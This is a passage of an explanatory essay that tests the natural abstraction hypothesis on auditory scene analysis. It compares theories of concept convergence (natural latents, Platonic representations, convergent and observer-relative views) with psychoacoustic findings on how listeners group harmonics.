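# Do neural networks learn to group sounds as people do? Auditory scene analysis as a test of the natural abstraction hypothesis

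## What is the convergence claim, and why test it on hearing?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that a wide range of learners, including people and artificial neural networks, come to use roughly the same high-level concepts, and that these are largely the concepts humans already use. It comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want, and most discussion of it concerns concepts such as trees, cars and people. Hearing is a narrower and more precise test case. When several things make noise at once, a listener receives one mixed signal but hears separate things in it, such as a voice, a piano and a passing car. Psychologists have spent decades working out which parts of a mixture people assign to which thing, and engineers can now give the same recordings to networks. If the hypothesis holds for sound, networks should divide mixtures much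 as people do, at least where the human division reflects the structure of the world rather than a peculiarity of the human ear.

### The hypothesis and its parts

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, split the hypothesis into three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. For example, a gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that many kinds of learner find and use approximately the same summaries. Wentworth regards the first two claims as questions for experiment and convergence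 as partly a question for proof. Wentworth and Lorell later attempted this kind of proof in *Natural Latents* (2025).

A plucked string illustrates these claims. A few numbers describe most of the sound that reaches a listener across the room: when the string began to move, how fast it vibrates, how loud it is and how quickly it dies away. Abstractability means that such a short summary exists. If people hear "a note" with a beginning, a pitch and a loudness, they use the same summary. Convergence would require a network trained on recordings to track the same quantities and to treat the note as one item. These claims can fail separately. For example, two networks might divide a mixture of sounds in the same way, but not as any listener would.

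*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) adds that the hypothesis also needs the useful summaries to be roughly discrete. A learner could track a gear's speed and its temperature, or it could track a blend, such as twice the speed plus three times the temperature. If every blend worked equally well, there would be a continuum of slightly different concepts, and two learners would have little reason to settle on the same one. The hypothesis does not need every learner to have all the summaries. Someone who has never encountered snow lacks the concept of snow, and a network that has never encountered overlapping voices may lack a grouping that people have.

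Critics doubt that natural abstractions are discrete. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, one commenter distinguished a "useful abstraction hypothesis", that compact summaries exist and work, from a "unique" version, that each thing has a single natural summary. Only the unique version would guarantee that humans and machines think in the same terms. Another commenter pointed to traditional Polynesian navigators, who track an imagined reference island against the stars. Western anthropologists had great trouble understanding their methods. Both groups had the same sea and stars to work with, but they used different tools and had a different task.

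Alignment researchers care about the outcome because people value things at this level of description. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview for the podcast AXRP, Wentworth gives the examples of trousers, windows and trees, rather than fluctuations in quantum fields. If an AI system forms such concepts on its own, researchers can hope to find them inside it and use them to specify goals. In the luckiest case that Chan, Lang and Jenner describe, human values are themselves among the shared concepts, and even crude alignment methods might work. If AI systems do not share human concepts by default, researchers have reason to work harder to make them do so. Grouping sounds is a long way from human values, so agreement there would be weak evidence about them. Disagreement would be stronger evidence, because the physics of sound provides the same strong cues to every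 learner.

Evidence from networks in general is mixed. Chan, Lang and Jenner list image networks that develop similar features, but also networks that came to represent a task differently despite having the same architecture and seeing the same data in the same order. A newer dispute concerns the Platonic representation hypothesis, the proposal by Huh and colleagues in 2024 that increasingly capable models converge on one shared statistical representation of the world. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the width and depth of networks inflate the usual similarity scores. After they corrected for the score expected by chance, most of the evidence for agreement in overall geometry disappeared. Networks still tended to agree on which items were a given item's nearest neighbours, although, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation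 Hypothesis?* (2026) notes, the distances between those items did not match in the same way. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that applying the correction to the best score across layers can itself remove the effect, so whether models converge remains an open question.

Scores of this kind compress thousands of comparisons into one number, so they reveal little about which distinctions two learners share. Finding that out requires a domain with few distinctions, which an experimenter can vary one at a time.

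### From air pressure to cochleagram

Sound is a small, rapid variation in air pressure. A waveform is the record of that pressure over time at one place, such as a microphone or an eardrum. The simplest waveform is a pure tone, a smooth, regular oscillation whose frequency is the number of cycles per second, measured in hertz (Hz). Young people with normal hearing detect frequencies from about 20 to 20,000 Hz, according to Noba's teaching module *Hearing*. Most natural sounds contain many frequencies at once, and each single-frequency component is called a partial.

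When a waveform repeats regularly, its partials all lie at whole-number multiples of the repetition rate. This rate is called the fundamental frequency, or F0, and listeners hear it as pitch. In speech, F0 is the rate at which the vocal cords vibrate. A tone with an F0 of 100 Hz can have partials at 100, 200, 300, 400 Hz and so on. Each partial completes a whole number of cycles in a hundredth of a second, so their sum repeats 100 times a second. If an experimenter removes the 100 Hz partial and keeps the rest, the sum still repeats 100 times a second, and listeners generally still hear the same pitch.

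The inner ear splits the waveform into frequency bands. A membrane runs along the cochlea, a coiled tube filled with fluid. The membrane's thickness and stiffness change from one end to the other, so each place on it vibrates most strongly at its own frequency. Nerve fibres at each place respond to a limited range around that frequency. The handbook chapter *Audition* (McDermott, 2018) describes the arrangement as a set of band-pass filters, each passing one range of frequencies and blocking the rest. The filters get wider as frequency rises, from several hundred hertz to several thousand. The cochlea also compresses amplitude, which spans a factor of about 100,000 across audible sounds, into a response that spans a factor of only ten to a hundred. A common approximation is to raise the amplitude to the power 0.3, which turns a ratio of 100,000 into one of about 32.

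A cochleagram is a computed imitation of this output, drawn with time on one axis, frequency on the other, and sound energy as brightness. The lower partials of a sung vowel appear in it as a stack of horizontal bands. Tuckute and colleagues (2023), in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, used 211 filters between 50 and 10,000 Hz, with spacing and widths modelled on the human ear, and then compressed the filters' output. *From sound to source* (2026), which compares how people and models recognise everyday noises, also used 211 filters, but over a wider range, and compressed their output by raising it to the power of 0.3.

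### Why a mixture does not determine its sources

When two people speak at once, the pressure at the eardrum is at every instant the sum of what each voice would have produced alone, and the listener receives only that sum. Scientific American's *Audio Alchemy* likens separating the voices to finding x and y when x plus y equals 10. The numbers could be 3 and 7, or 4 and 6, or even −20 and 30, because pressure can also fall below its resting value.

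A waveform is a long run of such sums. Here are four successive instants of a mixture, with two pairs of voices that would each produce it:

| | Instant 1 | Instant 2 | Instant 3 | Instant 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice A | 3 | 5 | −2 | −4 |
| Voice B | 7 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| Mixture | 10 | 4 | −5 | −2 |
| Other voice A | 4 | 1 | −5 | 0 |
| Other voice B | 6 | 3 | 0 | −2 |

One second of two mixed voices, recorded at 20,000 samples per second, gives 20,000 sums with 40,000 unknowns. More data does not help, because every new sample adds two new unknowns. Any waveform could be voice A, because subtracting it from the mixture leaves a voice B that fits perfectly. A real listener also does not know how many sources there are. Problems like this, where many solutions fit the data, are called ill-posed.

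Knowledge of how sources behave makes the problem solvable. *Audio Alchemy* gives a game with two dice, one fair and one loaded so that it always lands on the same unknown number. A player learns only the totals, which are 9, 8, 5 and 10. The 9 rules out 1 and 2 for the loaded die, since the fair die cannot show more than 6. The 8 rules out nothing more. The 5 rules out 5 and 6, and the 10 rules out 3. The loaded die must therefore show 4, and the fair one showed 5, 4, 1 and 6. The player could not solve any of the four sums without assuming that the loaded die never changes. That assumption can also mislead. Suppose the loaded die showed 3 for three throws and someone then swapped it for one that shows 6. The totals could be exactly the same, and the player would answer 4 with complete confidence. In many auditory illusions, an experimenter similarly builds a signal that breaks a regularity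 on which hearing depends.

Vision faces a related but milder difficulty. McDermott (2009), in *The cocktail party problem*, points out that a near object hides a far one and so determines the image at that spot, while the sound energy at any time and frequency is a sum over every source present. The nearest visual equivalent would be a world of transparent objects. Even so, in a mixture of eight talkers, listeners can partly understand the one they are trying to follow.

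Albert Bregman, a psychologist at McGill University, gave the name auditory scene analysis to the task of working out which parts of a mixed signal came from which source. He borrowed the name from computer vision, where early programs had to decide which visible fragments in a pile of objects belonged to the same object. Programmers called this the scene analysis problem, and in the 2008 lecture *ASA at McGill* Bregman recalled seeing the same problem in pictures of mixed sound. King and Walker (2020), in *Listening in complex acoustic scenes*, define auditory scene analysis in nearly the same terms, as grouping the attributes that belong to one source and segregating them from those of others. Grouping cues correspond to the constant die. They are properties of sound components, such as starting at the same moment, that make listeners hear the components as parts of one sound.

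### What a network represents

A neural network is a chain of stages, or layers. Each stage takes in a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them, applies a simple function to each sum (such as replacing negative values with zero), and passes the new list on. The first stage takes in the waveform or cochleagram, and the last produces the network's answer, such as a probability for each word in a vocabulary. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the answers are mostly right, and usually nobody specifies what the stages in between should compute.

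A stage's representation of a sound is the set of numbers it produces for that sound. The representation is learned because training set the weights. A single number seldom means much alone, and number 57 in one network has no particular counterpart in another, so it makes sense to compare learners by which sounds receive nearly the same numbers and which receive different ones. Convergence between a network and a listener means that their representations draw the same distinctions, although one came from training and the other from evolution and experience.

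### Why hearing is a good place to look

With sound, an experimenter can know the correct answer, which isn't possible for most human concepts. Someone who mixes two recordings knows exactly what each source contributed, and someone who synthesises a tone partial by partial can mistune or delay one partial without changing anything else. The physics of vibrating strings, vocal cords and columns of air also explains why certain regularities in sound hold, so researchers can ask whether a learner picked up a fact about the world or something else.

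In an illusion, what people hear differs from what the signal contains. Bregman's early experiments used a repeating loop of three high and three low tones that alternated, each lasting about a tenth of a second. About half of the students who listened instead described three high tones followed by three low ones, or the reverse. Their hearing had split the loop into two streams, sequences that each seem to come from one source, and they lost track of the timing between the streams. A network that gave the true order would be more accurate than those students but less like them, and a test of accuracy alone would score this as a success.

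People and networks can also receive the same input, since the same audio file can be played through headphones and fed to a network. Passing the audio through a simulated cochlea first makes the network's input even closer to a person's, but it also builds part of the human solution into the network. Some of the agreement that researchers then find may come from the simulated cochlea rather than from anything the network learned.

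### Three senses of sharing a category

The claim that a network has the same category as a listener can mean at least three things. One example of such a category is harmonicity, the relation among partials that are all multiples of one fundamental frequency (F0).

In the least demanding sense, a network represents harmonicity if a simple classifier, trained on the activity at some stage, can tell harmonic sounds from inharmonic ones. The waveform already contains everything needed to make that distinction. The result becomes interesting when a simple classifier does better on a later stage than on the cochleagram, because the network has then made the distinction easier to make.

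Saying that a network uses information about harmonicity is a stronger claim than saying it carries that information. A network could carry it through every stage and still separate two voices by their starting times. To test whether the network uses harmonicity, a researcher has to shift the partials so that they no longer share a fundamental, keep the rest of the sound as close to the original as possible, and see whether the network's performance falls.

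Shared errors reveal more about how two learners work than shared correct answers do, because two learners that are always right will agree even if they work differently. If both go wrong on the same signals, in the same direction and to a similar degree, accuracy alone cannot explain the match. In practice, a network can be competent without making human-like errors. The *Auditory Illusion Benchmark for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) tested networks that take in sound and answer questions about it in words. Illusions that depend on low-level acoustics consistently fooled people, while the models ranged from partly agreeing with people to strictly following the physical signal. A shared error still doesn't prove a shared concept. A network with a simulated cochlea will reproduce errors that begin in the cochlea, and one that learned from human descriptions of sounds may have taken the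 human answer from those descriptions.

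## Why would different learners arrive at the same groupings?

A listener and a network might group the same partials because the structure of the sounds makes that grouping useful, or because they have similar early auditory processing, the same task or the same recordings to learn from. Both explanations fit most ordinary experiments, so choosing between them requires a theory precise enough to show where their predictions differ. Wentworth and Lorell's theory of natural latents is the most exact version of the claim that the structure of the world determines the groupings, and it is easy to apply to sound because the physics of a note is simple enough to write down.

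### Natural latents

A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that a learner does not observe but uses to explain what it does observe. For example, the bias of a die is a latent that helps explain its rolls. In *Natural Latents*, two agents, Alice and Bob, each build a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both observe two things, X₁ and X₂, but they may explain them with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

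Their answer has two conditions. Mediation means that the latent accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Here Λ is the latent and the bar means "given". To someone who knows Λ, learning X₁ gives no further clue to X₂. Redundancy means that either observation is enough to fix the latent by itself:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂

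A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer in any one region gives the temperature of the whole gas, so temperature is redundant. It also mediates, because once the temperature is known, the exact motion of the molecules in one region does not help predict the motion of molecules in a distant one.

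The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. Suppose Alice's latent is redundant, meaning she can compute it as either f₁(X₁) or f₂(X₂) and always get the same answer. Suppose Bob's latent is a mediator, meaning X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value. Then f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent given that value. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, so each value of Bob's latent allows only one value of Alice's, which makes hers a function of his.

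Only a natural latent can provide this guarantee. Bob may use any mediator, including X₁ itself or X₂ itself. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must be determined by X₁ alone and by X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. When both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this. The two results nearly always match. Someone who saw only the second batch would be uncertain about the first result by 0.058 bits on average. It follows from the theorem that someone who knew only the coin's bias would be uncertain about that result by at most about 0.12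 bits on average.

All of this assumes agreement on observables, meaning that Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. They can disagree about the rest of the world. They must also divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, and Bob's latent must explain everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. A trained network need not meet any of these conditions. A speech recogniser, for example, learns to output words, not to predict one half of a cochleagram from the other.

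Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that learners have reason to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observations, so it is useful to a system that must predict some observations from others through a narrow channel. It is also the largest variable that can be determined from any single observation, so it is useful to a system that must cope with missing input. Listeners often have to do this. For example, when a passing lorry drowns out the low partials of a voice, they have to follow the voice by its high partials.

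### A worked example with five partials

Wentworth and Lorell do not apply their theory to sound, so the example that follows is a constructed illustration and not a published result. A note has partials at 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1000 Hz. The learner receives the frequencies without labels such as "fourth partial", and takes as the fundamental the highest frequency of which they are all whole-number multiples. (Lower candidates such as 100 Hz fit too, but they would require many partials to be missing.) Here are two ways to divide the observations:

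| Division | One part | Fundamental | Other part | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and high | 200, 400, 600 Hz | 200 Hz | 800, 1000 Hz | 200 Hz |
| Odd and even | 200, 600, 1000 Hz | 200 Hz | 400, 800 Hz | 400 Hz |

If X₁ is the low group and X₂ the high group, the fundamental is redundant, because either group alone gives 200 Hz. It is not redundant if X₁ holds the odd-numbered partials and X₂ the even ones, because partials at 400 and 800 Hz are also the two lowest partials of a 400 Hz note. A learner that knew it had the even partials could halve its answer, but sounds don't come labelled that way. A single partial is even more ambiguous, since one at 800 Hz could belong to a note at 800, 400 or 200 Hz, among others.

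These cases differ only in how they divide the same sound into observations. An earlier version of *Natural Latents*, from March 2025, used a condition that depends less on the division. It required only that the learner could lose any one observation without losing information about the latent. Five separate partials meet that condition, since any four of them still have 200 Hz as their highest common fundamental. The current condition gives a cleaner theorem but is harder for a sound to meet.

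Mediation raises a different problem, because partials share more than a fundamental. Suppose notes in the learner's world have one of 16 equally likely fundamentals, begin in one of 32 equally likely time slots, and follow one of 8 equally likely envelopes (curves of loudness over time). The three vary independently, every partial of a note reflects all of them, and any other variation in the partials is unrelated noise. The fundamental carries 4 bits, the starting time 5 and the envelope 3, so the low and high groups have 12 bits in common.

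| Latent | Shared bits explained | Shared bits left over |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | 4 | 8 |
| Fundamental and onset time | 9 | 3 |
| Fundamental, onset time and envelope | 12 | 0 |

If a learner tracks only the fundamental and hears the low group start at 0.3 seconds, it can predict that the high group starts then too, so the groups are not independent given the fundamental. Adding onset time to the latent does not make them independent, because a swell in one group still predicts a swell in the other. They become independent only when the latent also includes the envelope.

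The complete latent is close to what a listener would call a note, and its ingredients correspond to three grouping cues: harmonicity, common onset and common fate. This is the theory's best case in hearing, because the cues that psychologists found in human listeners also follow from what any learner needs to predict one frequency region from another. But the example assumes that real partials share these quantities as neatly as the invented ones do. In a plucked string, the higher partials usually die away sooner, so the shared quantity would have to be something that shapes the envelopes, such as when and how hard the player plucked.

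Dividing the sound in time gives a different latent. Either half of a long, steady note is enough to determine its pitch, but the second half doesn't show when the note began, so the latent excludes onset time. A cochleagram separates sound by frequency before learning starts. A network that receives one therefore starts with a division that a raw waveform does not supply, and some of the theorem's conditions come from the engineer's choice of input.

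Pitch also has to mean the same thing across sources. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* starts from the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. It proves that a latent which is robustly natural over a mixture of situations is also natural over each situation in the mixture. Applied to sound, this result would let a learner who hears both voices and violins use one notion of fundamental frequency for both.

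### Redundant information and its critics

The theory of natural latents developed from a looser account. *Natural Abstractions* separates the convergence claim, which it calls the universality hypothesis, from the redundant information hypothesis. The second hypothesis is that the shared abstractions are functions of information that is repeated in many places in the world or conserved over time. Networks could group sounds as people do for reasons unrelated to redundancy, which would support only the universality hypothesis.

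Redundant information can be defined as whatever survives indefinitely under repeated resampling. For the five-partial note, we discard one partial and draw a replacement at random from those that would fit the other four, then do the same for each partial in turn, over and over. Any detail that belonged to a single partial disappears the first time that partial is replaced. The fundamental persists because the remaining partials determine it at every step.

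Chan, Lang and Jenner object that results of this sort concern which information an abstraction contains, and leave out how a learner encodes it. This is a large omission for audio networks. Two networks might both retain the fundamental frequency, one in a form that a simple classifier can extract and the other mixed with loudness and timbre, but they would count as the same under the theory. They also found that several key claims lacked proofs. Wentworth agreed that he had overclaimed in places. In particular, he had assumed that redundant information would fit into a few numbers, because it does in familiar physical examples, and he accepted that this may not hold in general.

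The small size of a note is another difficulty. Information theorists have long tried to divide the information that several variables give about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts, where synergistic information is available only from the variables together. But they have proved that no definition of redundancy can have all the properties they wanted. Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he expects a satisfactory definition only for very large systems. A gas is large enough, but a note has perhaps a dozen audible partials. A note also mixes redundant and synergistic information. A partial at 400 Hz suggests a fundamental of 400 Hz and a partial at 600 Hz suggests 600 Hz, but together they suggest 200 Hz. Information about the fundamental is therefore partly synergistic between single partials, but redundant between the low and high groups.

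### How much noise can a shared concept survive?

Exact natural latents almost never exist outside constructed examples. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) illustrates this with a random bit and a copy of it, each seen by a different observer. If the copy is perfect, both observers can read off the same bit, and the shared concept is exact. If an unrelated random bit replaces the copy one time in a hundred, the observations still share 0.955 bits of information, but the observers can no longer extract anything that is certain to match.

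*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) derives an equation for approximate natural latents that holds for any latent and any two observations. Each observation alone may give less information about the latent than both together. The sum of these two shortfalls equals the information in the latent, minus the information the observations share, plus any of that shared information the latent fails to explain. For the fundamental alone in the worked example, the sum is 4 − 12 + 8 = 0, so redundancy is perfect, but mediation is poor because the latent leaves 8 of the 12 units of shared information unexplained.

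When the observations are normally distributed and the latent explains all of their agreement, each observation leaves up to half a bit of the latent undetermined. This uncertainty rises towards half a bit as the observations become more alike, but falls to zero only when they are identical. For example, after one long run of rolls from a biased die, a second run of the same length doubles the sample and so halves the variance of the estimated bias. Halving the variance adds half a bit of information about the bias, however long the runs are. The conclusion drawn from this result is that two observers with different views never hold exactly the same concept.

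A loss of this size hardly matters for grouping. Halving a variance reduces the typical error by a factor of about 1.4. A listener who can estimate a fundamental frequency to within 1 Hz and another who can estimate it to within 0.7 Hz would assign the same partials to the same note.

The counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* is a more serious problem. It involves a channel that takes in a million random bits and outputs a million. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, but gives a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰ that the two are unrelated. Bob is almost certain that they are unrelated, and gives the same small probability that the output is a copy. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits on a standard measure, yet Alice's natural latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. Two learners can therefore nearly agree about observables,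 by this measure, without sharing concepts.

Wentworth and Lorell partly solved this problem by showing that the mismatch is bounded if both agents construct their latents by the resampling method. The bound weakens as the number of variables grows, and they call it mediocre. One commenter doubted that realistic agents would have this problem, because an agent with two incompatible hypotheses would keep a separate set of concepts for each and weigh the hypotheses. Human listeners seem to do something similar with Bregman's loop of tones, which they can hear as one stream or two.

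### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) bases a similar expectation on how networks learn. It argues that larger networks and more varied data and tasks drive representations towards a single model of the world.

Huh and colleagues argue that each added task narrows the choice of representations, because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. A network that only has to detect a smoke alarm can rely on a single frequency band, but one that must transcribe speech, name instruments and follow one talker among several has far fewer ways to succeed. Size also matters because a small network may be unable to form the best representation, in which case two small networks will learn different substitutes. Large networks could in principle fit their data in many complicated ways, but training tends to favour simple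 solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency grows with size.

They also prove convergence for an idealised case. A contrastive learner is a network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. The best such learner arranges its representations so that the similarity of two observations equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

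PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

This quantity measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. Suppose energy at 400 Hz is present in 10% of brief moments, energy at 600 Hz also in 10%, and both in 4%. By chance, both would be present in 1%, so they occur together four times as often as they would by chance, which is 2 bits. The learner would represent the two as similar, which is a rudimentary form of grouping.

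If every sensor records events faithfully, these statistics are the same for all sensors, and networks trained on pictures, text or sound should learn the same similarities between events. Huh and colleagues checked this by arranging colours according to which ones occur near each other in images, and colour words according to which ones occur near each other in text. The two arrangements were roughly the same, and both resembled human judgements of which colours are alike.

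The proof requires observations to be bijective, meaning that each event produces one observation and each observation could have come from only one event. Mixed sound breaks this requirement because countless pairs of voices add up to the same waveform. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align, but argues that the co-occurrence statistics are identical in every modality because of the bijectivity assumption. It adds that representations could not converge to a set of statistics, because a set of statistics is not itself a representation.

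Huh and colleagues acknowledge the restriction. They argue instead that agreement can rise only as far as the information that two inputs share, and they found that language and vision models agreed more when captions described images in greater detail. In hearing, a listener and a network can receive the same waveform and so lose the same information. The main obstacle is that they must then choose among the many sets of sources that would fit the waveform, and the proof does not cover that choice.

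The measured agreement between language and vision models is also modest. It reached 0.16 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the shortfall is noise or a real difference. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrected for chance when comparing a language model's ability with its similarity to vision models. The correction cut the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was judged by a common measure of overall geometry, but left it near 0.85 when similarity was judged by nearest neighbours. If the same holds for sound, two networks may place the same notes closest together but put different distances between a mistuned note and a tuned one.

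Others dispute the explanation for the scores rather than the scores themselves. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that models and their capacity are unlikely to explain alignment fully, because a representation also depends on the data researchers feed in. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the alignment may consist of spurious correlations, and calls for tests of how a system uses its representations. Huh and colleagues cite similarities between networks and brains as support for their view, and *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses such similarities to test the hypothesis, but those comparisons also raise the question of how each system uses its representations.

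### Convergence that depends on shared pressures

The convergent abstraction hypothesis, proposed in 2026, holds that learners often form the same concepts, but that this does not show the concepts are part of the world's own structure. It is based on an analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors because they all had to move fast through water. Squid hunt in the same water but look nothing like them because they lack the backbone that this body plan depends on. Likewise, learners should form the same abstractions when they have similar data, tasks and limits, and may stop doing so when one of these changes.

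The best evidence for this view comes from vision. Image classifiers agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples, but faint noise designed to mislead a classifier can make it label an apple as a toaster, while people still see an apple. When researchers trained classifiers on copies of each image at several resolutions, the networks became much harder to fool, and the alterations that did fool them made sense to people. For instance, the alteration that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and left the white areas to look like snow. Human-like categories emerged from the same kind of photographs only once the design included a constraint on scale. Networks and people could likewise agree about ordinary recordings but disagree about altered ones, and tests that use only natural sound would miss this.

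Defenders of natural abstractions can reasonably reply that shared pressures are often facts about the world. Unrelated animals evolved wings because the physics of flight allows few alternatives, and a short description of a vibrating string is useful to any learner with limited memory. The convergent view is also hard to refute, because its supporters can attribute any failure to converge to some difference in task or design. It becomes testable when they name in advance the pressure that matters, such as the need to follow speech in noise, and predict that a grouping will appear and disappear with it.

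### Human ears and human recordings

A more sceptical view is that convergence mostly reflects what the learners already have in common. *Abstractions are not Natural* questions what a defender of the hypothesis would accept as a counterexample, since they could explain away each candidate by pointing to a difference between the learners. For example, they could say that a system with a black-and-white camera lacks the concept of blue because its sensor is different, and that someone who has never met a laptop lacks that concept because their environment is different.

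Goals can have the same effect. In one small game, a player can change the colour of any square on a six-by-six grid. If it scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half, a short program for playing well will use the categories "top half" and "bottom half". If it scores points for a white rim and a black centre, the program will use "rim" and "centre", although the grid and the player's view of it are unchanged. A player with unlimited memory needs no categories, since it can store an instruction for each of the 36 squares. The post argues that once the hypothesis requires similar sensors, environments, constraints and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems think alike.

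Wentworth replied in the comments that he accepts only part of this list. He agrees that learners need mostly the same environment. He thinks different sensors delay convergence but don't prevent it. For example, people cannot see radio waves or ultraviolet light, but they came to use both concepts as their abilities grew. He does not think learners need similar goals and constraints, and he said that a failure to converge when these differ would be one of the clearest results that could falsify his hypothesis. But he does think the learners must have become capable in a fairly general way.

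That last condition makes the hypothesis hard to refute with many of the available experiments. If a network that has only learned to recognise words ignores a cue that people use, Wentworth could answer that narrow learners need only some of the natural abstractions. The hypothesis can still be tested because it also requires abstractions to be discrete. A word recogniser might use harmonicity or do without it, but it should not rely on a blend of harmonicity, loudness and spacing that no other learner uses.

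Other critics draw on physics, using the example of temperature. The usual definition of entropy requires someone to divide the possible states of a gas into cells, and nothing in the motion of the molecules dictates the size of the cells. Similarly, a 100 Hz buzz is a series of separate pulses when analysed in 2-millisecond windows and a stack of steady partials when analysed in 100-millisecond windows. Neither description is more correct, and a creature with a much faster or slower ear than ours might find a different one natural. But both descriptions give the same fundamental frequency, since the pulses come 100 times a second and the partials are 100 Hz apart. The choice of scale therefore affects how a learner would express the fundamental more than whether there is one to find.

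The critics' argument about data is harder to answer. Even a collection of every available dataset contains only what people chose to measure, with instruments they built for their own purposes. Audio is an extreme case because microphones and file formats cover roughly the range of human hearing, common compression methods discard detail that listeners would not notice, and much of what people record is speech and music, which people produce for human ears. The harmonic partials of a string are a real regularity, not something the microphone creates. But they are far more common in such recordings than in recordings of wind, water and insects, so a network trained on speech and music may rely on them more heavily.

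### What each view predicts for hearing

Most networks that researchers compare with listeners were trained on recordings made by and for people, often passed through a simulated cochlea, and on tasks that people also perform. All four views predict a fair amount of agreement under these conditions, so finding it does little to show which view is right. The views predict different results when a researcher changes one condition and holds the others fixed.

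| View | Groupings that networks should share with people | What should alter them | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions | Those that summarise what the parts of a sound have in common, such as fundamental, onset and envelope | Mainly a change in the regularities of the sounds themselves | Broadly capable networks that hear the same sounds and settle on different groupings |
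| Platonic representation | Those that follow from how often sounds occur together | Size, and variety of data and tasks | Larger and more general networks that are no more alike than small, narrow ones |
| Convergent abstraction | Those for which network and listener faced the same pressures | A change in task, design or training sounds | Groupings that survive large changes in all of these |
| Observer-relative | Those that come from human-like ears and human recordings | A change in the simulated ear or in the choice of recordings | Human groupings in a network with an unfamiliar ear and no human-made sound |

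The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that a capable network will learn to use harmonicity even without a simulated cochlea, provided that harmonic sources are common in its training data. On the convergent view, the task must also reward separating these sources. A network trained only on one voice at a time may not learn to group sounds by harmonicity, even if it represents pitch well.

Predictions about illusions differ more sharply. If groupings summarise real regularities, a network should mishear the same signals as people when an experimenter breaks one of those regularities, such as the rule that partials which start together come from one source. It should not share errors that begin in the human cochlea unless its designers included a simulated cochlea. On the observer-relative view, shared errors should depend mainly on the simulated ear and the recordings, and fade when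 a researcher replaces them. The Platonic hypothesis is hard to apply to illusions because it predicts that networks converge on an accurate model of the world, and an illusion is a mistake. As networks grow, they should agree more with one another, but they could agree less with human listeners wherever the signal contains enough information to avoid the mistake.

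## Which parts of a sound do people hear as one?

Listeners tend to hear partials as one sound when the partials are multiples of one fundamental, start together or change together. In the worked example of a five-partial note, any learner has a reason to track all three properties, but the example doesn't determine how much weight each should carry. Psychologists have measured these weights in people, usually by changing one property of a sound that listeners hear as one until they hear two. People are very sensitive to mistuning and to differences in starting time, while shared changes in frequency alone have little effect on grouping. A network that groups sounds as people do should show the same differences in sensitivity.

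### One partial out of tune

The standard test of harmonicity mistunes one partial of a tone that has many. Moore, Glasberg and Peters (1986), in *Thresholds for hearing mistuned partials as separate tones in harmonic complexes*, used tones with 10 or 12 equally strong partials. On half the trials every partial was in tune, and on the other half one of the first six was too high or too low. Listeners reported hearing either a single sound with one pitch, or a complex tone plus a pure tone that did not belong to it. After each block of eight trials, the mistuning shrank by a factor of 1.4 if the listener had done well and grew by the same factor if not, until it settled around the smallest mistuning at which the listener could reliably hear the partial as a second sound.

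For most tones lasting 410 milliseconds, this threshold was between 1% and 3% of the partial's frequency, depending on the listener. For example, the third partial of a 200 Hz tone is normally at 600 Hz, and three of the listeners needed an average shift of 1.3%, or about 8 Hz, to hear it as a separate tone. Moore and colleagues tested only four people, three of whom were members of the research team, and all four had a lot of practice. Later experiments with other listeners found thresholds in the same range.

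People notice that something is wrong with a tone more easily than they hear two sounds in it. In an earlier experiment, the same three listeners could use any cue to detect the mistuning, and they detected a shift of 0.29% in the sixth partial. They needed a shift of 2.1% to hear that partial as a separate tone. A slightly mistuned high partial beats against its neighbours, meaning that their sum rapidly rises and falls in loudness, which listeners hear as roughness. A network could also use beats to tell mistuned tones from tuned ones, without assigning the partial to a different source.

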